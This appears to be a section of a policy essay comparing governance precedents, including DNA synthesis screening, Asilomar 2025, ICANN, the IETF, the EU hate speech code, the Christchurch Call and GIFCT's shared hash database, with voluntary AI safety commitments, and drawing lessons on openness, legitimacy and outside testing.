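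In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. In July 2026, nearly a year after that deadline, the Congressional Research Service could find no replacement, according to Legis1 (2026). Officials have promised to update ASPR's page on the old framework, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, once a new one is available.

A new framework would still not cover private buyers. The advocacy group ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) asked Congress for clearer authority to regulate sales that involve no federal money. In June 2026, scientists, national security experts and former White House officials called for compulsory screening in an open letter, according to GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

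Such a law would probably benefit the consortium's existing members. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* presents this as an advantage, since companies that screen would gain on those that refuse. Critics of AI rules fear this effect, but here it is a poor reason to oppose the law, because the law would most burden the sellers that now create the danger.

### Asilomar at fifty

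About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for a summit called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". The organisers invited social scientists, artists, people from campaign groups and 50 "Next Generation Leaders". One of these younger guests wrote, in an account published by GMWatch, that most participants still effectively worked in biotechnology. Another participant wrote on the ISAAA AfriCenter site of being "among the few Africans" there.

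The agenda was also wider and included AI in biotechnology, synthetic cells and, this time, biological weapons. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Los Angeles Review of Books), Cobb recounts taking part in the debates on biological warfare.

The 1975 conference had produced one statement, whereas this one produced 27 "entreaties" on how to govern biotechnology, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. The organisers published an entreaty if at least 30 participants signed it, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. About a tenth of the participants could therefore publish an entreaty that everyone else disliked. The rule protects minority views but gives governments little idea which entreaties to act on.

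Inviting a wider range of people did not settle the argument about legitimacy. While the summit was under way, campaign groups and some academics challenged the democratic legitimacy of anything it might propose, according to GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025). The day after the summit ended, 50 scholars, officials and industry leaders discussed many of the same subjects at a smaller workshop at the Hoover Institution.

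The wider guest list may have made a single statement harder to agree on, but the agenda changed along with the guests, as it did at the AI summits. In 1975 the participants had one technique to discuss, a pause that many of them wanted to end, and an NIH committee ready to act the next day. The 2025 summit had a much broader subject, and no agency seems to have been waiting for its conclusions.

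### How much applies to AI?

Anthropic has already borrowed the idea of matching precautions to risk, loosely modelling the safety levels in its framework on the biosafety levels that laboratories use. But the NIH relaxed its rules when evidence showed a particular danger was small, while Anthropic dropped its promise to pause because competitors might not pause too. AI developers also lack tests that could settle many of the arguments about risk as effectively as the work on *E. coli* did.

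Asilomar's narrow focus is another warning for hosts of AI meetings. The biologists concentrated on germs escaping from a laboratory, much as frontier developers tend to concentrate on capabilities they can test for. Inviting a few outsiders on the last evening, as Berg did with the lawyers, is too late to broaden that focus.

The biggest difference between the biologists and AI companies is money. Most of the biologists in 1975 depended on public grants, so the NIH could turn their agreement into rules almost immediately. Leading AI companies pay for most of their own research and have far more to lose commercially from a pause. They are more like the DNA companies in this respect, whose experience suggests that competitors can agree on a fairly demanding standard and still leave a gap that only a law would close.

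An AI company that runs a closed model on its own computers can screen requests much as DNA sellers screen orders, watching for dangerous ones and refusing them. Screening is a poor fit for developers of open-weight models, who usually never see the requests, so their main chance to prevent misuse comes before release.

The 2024 framework for DNA may be the most useful precedent, because it pressured sellers through their customers. The American government could similarly go beyond its own contracts and tell grant recipients to buy AI services only from companies with an external safety auditor.

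## What do open and closed meetings in internet governance show?

Most biologists followed the NIH's rules because they needed its grants. In 1998 the American government had similar power over the internet because it controlled the *root*, the master list of endings, such as .com and .fr, that computers use to find a website. This control let the government turn a new private organisation into something close to a regulator, although the founders had written its rules in private.

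### How ICANN got its rules and its board

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) manages internet names and addresses. Before it existed, the computer scientist Jon Postel did much of this work through a small operation called the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), and the company Network Solutions had a monopoly on registering .com names. In June 1998 the Commerce Department asked the private sector, in a policy statement known as the White Paper, to form a nonprofit to take over. The department wanted a board that represented the internet's users and businesses around the world, and procedures that prevented capture by a self-interested faction.

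Two groups set to work on this. The International Forum on the White Paper held open meetings near Washington and in Geneva, Singapore and Buenos Aires. *The Boston Meeting On The IANA/NSI Draft 4 Articles And By-Laws*, written by some of the forum's participants as the Boston Working Group, says that more than a thousand people took part. Meanwhile, Postel and his lawyer, Joe Sims, drafted bylaws in private.

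Although the forum was open, it planned to finish at Harvard in September with an invitation-only session to write a proposal, followed by a public meeting to debate it. Tech Monitor reported that the organisers were drawing up the invitation list on a Friday morning and had cancelled both meetings by the afternoon. Nesson, Lessig and colleagues (1998) explained in *Berkman Center White Paper Meeting Cancelled* that IANA and Network Solutions, previously the two sides most at odds, were making progress in private talks.

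Those talks produced a joint draft on 17 September, but Postel's next draft, 11 days later, dropped Network Solutions. According to Tech Monitor (1998), ICANN's articles of incorporation seemed identical to that later draft, and the public was expected to get ten days to comment. The Commerce Department received at least two rival plans. One came from the Boston Working Group, critics of Postel who had reworked his text.

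Sims personally asked most of the nine initial directors to join, according to ICANN. They included telecoms and computing executives, a Japanese professor and the president of Radcliffe College. The founders wanted respected people who had stayed out of the fights over domain names. This was a sensible way to avoid partisans, but it meant few of the directors knew much about the system they would run. The founders had counted on Postel's reputation and expertise to make up for this, but he died on 16 October.

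The critics won some changes. That month a Commerce Department official raised concerns about the plan similar to those of the Boston Working Group and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. ICANN then amended its bylaws and said it was working on a permanent structure with directors elected by members, according to Internet News' *ICANN Passes New Bylaws to Answer Critics*. As with the European AI code, outsiders had more success once someone with power over the result took up their concerns.

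### The argument over public seats

The next fight was over elections. The public was supposed to choose nine directors, but ICANN put only five seats to a vote in October 2000. The initial directors had agreed to serve for one year and then stay off the permanent board for two, but they chose four of themselves to continue, The Harvard Crimson (2000) reported. "They promised us nine," complained Michael Froomkin, a law professor who followed ICANN closely. About 34,000 people voted in the election, or 45 per cent of registered members, according to ICANN.

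Two years later the board decided to phase out the five elected seats as well. Its argument was reasonable, since about one in 10,000 of the world's internet users had voted, and an organised campaign could have swung such an election. But ICANN had no good alternative for showing that it had public support. Weinberg (2000), in *ICANN and the Problem of Legitimacy*, argued that ICANN claimed to act by consensus but had no procedure for recognising whether a consensus existed.

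ICANN's weak legitimacy mattered less for .com, because the Commerce Department pressed Network Solutions to accept ICANN's authority. In return, the company kept its .com registry for years. ICANN could then apply its trademark dispute rules to everyone with a .com, .net or .org name through their contracts. It had to be more careful where it lacked this control. *Some Say ICANN Loses Legitimacy* (Wagner, 2002) pointed out that ICANN depended on the cooperation of the foreign registries that ran endings such as .uk and .de, and that some were unhappy.

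Private drafting got ICANN started within months of the White Paper, but people argued for years about who had authorised it. The American government did not give up its supervision of the root until 2016.

### Rough consensus among engineers

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) suggests what might have happened if ICANN had stayed open. It has written many of the internet's technical standards since 1986. It has no formal members, and anyone can join a mailing list and propose a standard. In 2025, 8,590 people took part, according to the IETF.

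A proposal begins as a draft that anybody can post. A working group adopts about one draft in five for further work, and about three-quarters of the adopted drafts become published documents. The group decides by *rough consensus*, which *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains. The chair asks whether anyone cannot live with a proposal, and why, because asking whether everyone likes it would always produce objections.

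Suppose an engineer objects that protocol X is clumsy and that Y would be simpler. Others reply that they already have working code similar to X, and that Y is riskier because it is untested. If the chair judges that the group has considered and answered the objection, the work can go ahead even if the engineer still disagrees, though she can appeal. Chairs sometimes ask people in a room to hum for or against an idea, which gives a sense of opinion without a formal count.

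Rough consensus is not supposed to depend on how many people are on each side. Resnick argues that a hundred people for and five against might not be rough consensus, while five for and a hundred against might be. So a company should not be able to win by sending a hundred employees. He also admits that groups had drifted from this ideal, letting majorities win or trading one bad idea for another.

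One stubborn participant can weaken a voluntary AI pledge by holding out for a softer text. Rough consensus prevents this at the IETF. But the IETF can overrule a company partly because nobody has to use its standards. If a government overruled an AI company in this way, the company would not sign the pledge.

### Who writes the standards?

Employees of large companies still write a large share of the documents. In *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021) identified the employers of about 80 per cent of document authors. The ten largest employers accounted for 35.4 per cent of authors in 2020, up from 25.6 per cent in 2001. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, employed about 12 per cent, Huawei 7.1 per cent and Google 3.8 per cent. North America's share of authors fell from 75 to 44 per cent over the same period, while Africa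 and South America each still had only about 0.5 per cent.

Discussion on the public mailing lists is concentrated too. *The Web We Weave*, by Khare, Karan and colleagues, mapped who replied to whom on the lists between 2000 and 2019. The best-connected tenth of participants sent almost 44 per cent of the emails. Of the 915 most influential authors in 2015–2019, measured by their links to other authors, 253 worked for Cisco, Huawei, Ericsson or Juniper.

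Khare and colleagues also tested whether they could predict which drafts a working group would adopt. A model based only on whether a draft's authors worked for any of 20 influential organisations would rank an adopted draft above a rejected one about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding features such as the authors' experience and connections raised this to 69 per cent. In a separate analysis, having an author from Cisco improved a draft's chances of adoption, while having one from China Mobile reduced them.

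This doesn't prove that working groups defer to Cisco. Its engineers may write better drafts, or pick problems that more people want to solve. An employer can also give its staff influence by paying them to stay. The median document took 1,170 days from first draft to publication in 2020, compared with 469 in 2001, and newcomers take longer than they used to to become one of the most influential participants. A volunteer from a small charity can join the mailing list as easily as a Cisco engineer, but probably can't spend three years on one document.

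However, the IETF has not simply become more closed. About 30 per cent of each year's authors are new. In the early 2000s, removing the most influential 5 per cent of participants would have cut the main discussion network by more than half; by 2015–2019, it would have taken the removal of about 15 per cent to have the same effect. *Two decades of IETF affiliations* (Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues, 2025) studied 6,940 organisations from 2001 to 2023 and found that their diversity first grew, then stayed flat or declined. The IETF is probably not unusual. According to *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025), earlier studies of the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for web pages, also found that large American and European companies predominated.

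### Four microphones in São Paulo

NETmundial, a conference in São Paulo in April 2014, tried to give equal standing to four groups: governments, companies, civil society, and academics and engineers. Brazil convened it after leaks revealed the extent of American surveillance, including of President Dilma Rousseff's communications. Each group had its own microphone, and the chairs took speakers from each in turn, so ministers had to queue like everyone else. People from all four groups also helped to organise the meeting and prepare the text.

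The resulting statement condemned mass and arbitrary surveillance in general terms. It left net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all traffic equally, for later discussion, although many civil society participants had wanted a commitment. Russia, India and Cuba did not support the statement. Equal speaking time seems to have given rights groups a better hearing than they got at the AI summits, but governments and companies could still reject their wording.

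### A hate speech code for four companies

By contrast, the European Commission negotiated its 2016 code of conduct on illegal hate speech with only Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. Terrorist attacks in Paris and Brussels had increased the pressure on governments to act against extremism online. The talks grew out of the EU Internet Forum, which consisted almost entirely of member states and American internet companies, according to EDRi (2016), a European network of digital rights groups. Some civil society groups joined discussions about hate speech, but the Commission kept them out of the negotiations on the code.

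EDRi and another rights group, Access Now, withdrew from the forum on 31 May 2016, the day the Commission presented the code. They left too late to affect the text, and leaving did not mean giving up a seat at the negotiations.

EDRi later used a freedom of information request to get drafts and correspondence. EDRi's *New documents reveal the truth behind the Hate Speech Code* (2016) recounts that the Commission wanted companies to remove clear cases of hate speech within 24 hours, but the companies promised only to review reports within that time. They would check a post against their own terms of service first, and against the law only if necessary. Member states saw the text a few days before the launch, too late to suggest changes. EDRi concluded that the Commission got its way on the descriptive part of the code, and the companies got theirs on what they would have to do.

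EDRi campaigns on these issues, but its account of the drafts is specific and is better evidence of bargaining than anything public about the AI pledges. Inviting EDRi might not have produced the text the Commission wanted. Its main complaint was that companies, instead of courts, would decide what people could say, so it would probably have argued for a code that stuck to the law. Such a code would have protected lawful posts better but perhaps led to fewer removals.

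### Did the companies remove more?

At the launch, Google said it already banned illegal hate speech and had efficient systems for reviewing complaints (Fortune, 2016). The first test suggested room for improvement. The Commission arranged for organisations across the EU to report posts they thought illegal and record what happened. The table gives the average results.

| Results published | Reports assessed within 24 hours (%) | Reported content removed (%) |
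|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40 | 28 |
| June 2017 | 51 | 59 |
| January 2018 | 82 | 70 |
| February 2019 | 89 | 72 |
| June 2020 | 90 | 71 |
| October 2021 | 81 | 63 |
| November 2022 | 64 | 64 |

The early improvement under the code was large, but legal pressure also contributed to it. The Commission kept hinting at legislation, and in 2017 Germany passed a law with fines of up to €50 million for platforms that systematically failed to deal with illegal posts. Some of the reported posts may have been legal, so a high removal rate is not necessarily good. The later decline is harder to explain. Companies may have lost interest as public attention moved elsewhere, or put their effort into preparing for a new EU law.

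Still, repeated outside testing gave the public a figure for each company that anyone could compare with last year's, which the Seoul commitments on AI have never done. Civil society groups did much of the testing. Michalon (2025), in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, calls their position "a bounded empowerment". This seems fair, because the groups could measure whether companies kept a promise but had not helped to write it.

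Other companies joined over the next six years. Instagram signed up in 2018, followed by Snapchat, the French services Dailymotion and Jeuxvideo.com, TikTok, LinkedIn, Rakuten Viber and Twitch. They accepted a text that four American companies had negotiated. Some belonged to companies that had already signed, so the number of names slightly overstates how widely the text spread.

In January 2025 the Commission brought a revised version of the code, which began in 2016 as an agreement among four companies, into the framework of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Signatories promised to review at least two-thirds of reports from designated monitors within 24 hours. Signing is still voluntary, but the Act requires the largest platforms to pay for annual independent audits, which also check compliance with any codes they have signed.

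### The Christchurch Call

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack live on Facebook. Two months later Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern of New Zealand and President Emmanuel Macron of France held a summit in Paris and launched the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments against terrorist and violent extremist content.

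Seventeen governments and the European Commission supported the Christchurch Call at the start. The governments were mostly from rich democracies, but India, Indonesia, Jordan and Senegal also supported it. The companies were Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter, YouTube and two much smaller French ones, Dailymotion and the search engine Qwant. Those two were probably included more because France was a co-host than because of their importance. About 30 more countries had joined by September 2019. The United States initially declined, citing free speech, but joined in 2021 after a change of president.

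Ardern met civil society groups in Paris the day before the launch, which left little time to change the text that governments and companies were about to announce. The Call later gave civil society a permanent advisory network, so the groups had more opportunity to influence how companies carried out the promises than to shape the promises themselves.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) took on much of the practical work. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube, the four companies that had agreed the hate speech code, founded it in 2017. In September 2019 they announced that it would become an independent organisation with its own staff. Governments and civil society got places on an advisory committee, while companies kept control of the board.

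### How companies share digital fingerprints

The forum's best-known tool is a shared database of *hashes*, strings of digits that act as fingerprints for images and videos. It works like this:

1. A member company finds, say, a terrorist recruitment video on its service and decides that it fits one of the database's categories.
2. Software converts the video into a hash. The company adds the hash and a label to the database, but not the video itself.
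3. Other members' software calculates hashes for material on their own services and looks for matches.
4. When it finds one, each company decides under its own rules whether to remove the material, send it to a human reviewer or leave it up.

The matching has to allow for small changes, or users could evade it by cropping a picture. One common method, which Facebook released for free, turns an image into 256 ones and zeros. Two unrelated images would differ in about 128 places. A slightly altered copy differs from the original in far fewer, so software can treat anything with 31 or fewer differences as a probable match.

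To join the forum, a company must ban terrorist activity in its terms of service, be able to receive and act on reports, publish regular transparency reports, and publicly commit to respecting human rights. The forum works with Tech Against Terrorism, an initiative that advises small companies on meeting these conditions.

Joining the forum can help small companies a great deal. In *The Rise of Content Cartels*, Douek (2020) describes JustPaste.it, a free site for sharing text and pictures that a Polish man ran alone. Supporters of the terrorist group ISIS began using it for propaganda, and he struggled to moderate posts in Arabic. He could have removed everything in Arabic, but joining the forum gave him a more precise way to find the propaganda.

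Here, large companies lowered a tiny company's costs by sharing what they had already built, whereas large companies can also raise their rivals' costs by backing expensive rules. The saving can be large, since YouTube spent more than $100 million on its system for detecting copyright violations. But access may still depend on size. Cloudflare, which provides services to other websites, complained that companies often had to "get big to get into the club" with the best tools for detecting images of child abuse, even though they increasingly needed those tools in order to grow.

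### Content cartels

Douek, a legal scholar, calls such arrangements *content cartels*, agreements between platforms to remove material together without adequate oversight. She accepts cooperation in principle and agrees that competition alone would not solve the problem, but she objects that outsiders could not see what was in the forum's database, find out who had added an item, or challenge its inclusion. After the Christchurch attack, the members announced that they had added more than 800 hashes, but outsiders could not check whether any came from news reports that used a few seconds of the footage.

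A shared list also spreads mistakes. In 2008 a British nonprofit put the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions on its list of child abuse images. Internet providers that used the list blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most British users could no longer edit any page on the site. Terrorist material is harder to classify than child abuse, because journalists and researchers have good reasons to share it. YouTube has deleted more than 100,000 videos from the Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of human rights abuses.

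Douek also warns that membership can make companies look responsible without changing much. Yahoo and Google helped found the Global Network Initiative in 2008, after scandals over their conduct in China. The initiative arranged human rights audits of its members, but the audits did not reveal how much data some members were sharing with the American government. The public learned that from leaks in 2013, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a founding member, resigned. The six companies that signed the White House accord could face the same problem if their auditors see only what the companies choose to show them.

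The forum's defenders can point to results. It now has a procedure for alerting members when an attacker streams a killing or publishes a manifesto, and an article in Tech Policy Press called this kind of coordination a marked improvement on the late 2010s. Douek notes that others credited the forum with keeping a video of a 2019 shooting in Halle, Germany, from going viral, though she thought outsiders had too little information to judge. A committee that debated every hash in public would be too slow during an attack.

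That is a good argument for letting companies act first, but it doesn't explain why nobody independent could inspect the database afterwards. The forum has since commissioned an outside assessment of its effects on human rights and published more about its categories. In slides from 2021, Douek still listed concerns including the lack of transparency and the lack of any way to correct mistakes. She noted that 72 per cent of the database was labelled as glorifying terrorism, a category with no clear definition. She also argued that EU regulation was making the forum "effectively mandatory", which would give a group of companies influence over how others complied with the law.

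### Who adopts the rules later?

Norms written by a few companies spread most reliably when outsiders had a practical reason to adopt them. Anyone who wanted a .com name had to accept ICANN's terms. Engineers use IETF standards because a browser with its own protocol couldn't load other people's pages. Even so, many IETF standards are never widely used. AI developers have no equivalent practical reason to adopt safety norms, since a chatbot works just as well without a published safety framework.

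The later signatories of the hate speech code are a closer comparison. TikTok and Twitch were growing in Europe, where they faced the same officials, journalists and advertisers as Facebook. Joining was probably easier than explaining why they hadn't. The equivalent AI companies would be developers that sell to cautious businesses or expect regulation. The companies that joined later seem to have cared little about how openly the founders had written the text, although rights groups cared a great deal.

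The companies least likely to join are often the ones that matter most. Douek recounts that when the messaging service Telegram removed ISIS accounts, their users moved to a service called Riot, and when Riot removed them, they moved to TamTam, which was smaller and less able to respond. Some of these services lacked staff, and free tools might have helped them. Others attract users because they remove very little, and only a law or pressure from their own suppliers is likely to change that.

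The signatories of the White House accord could make it more attractive to newcomers by giving small developers free tests for dangerous capabilities, much as the forum shared its hashes with JustPaste.it. They would have to be careful about who gets the most sensitive tests. They would also need to let independent researchers check the tests, because a flaw in a shared test could make every developer who relied on it miss the same danger.
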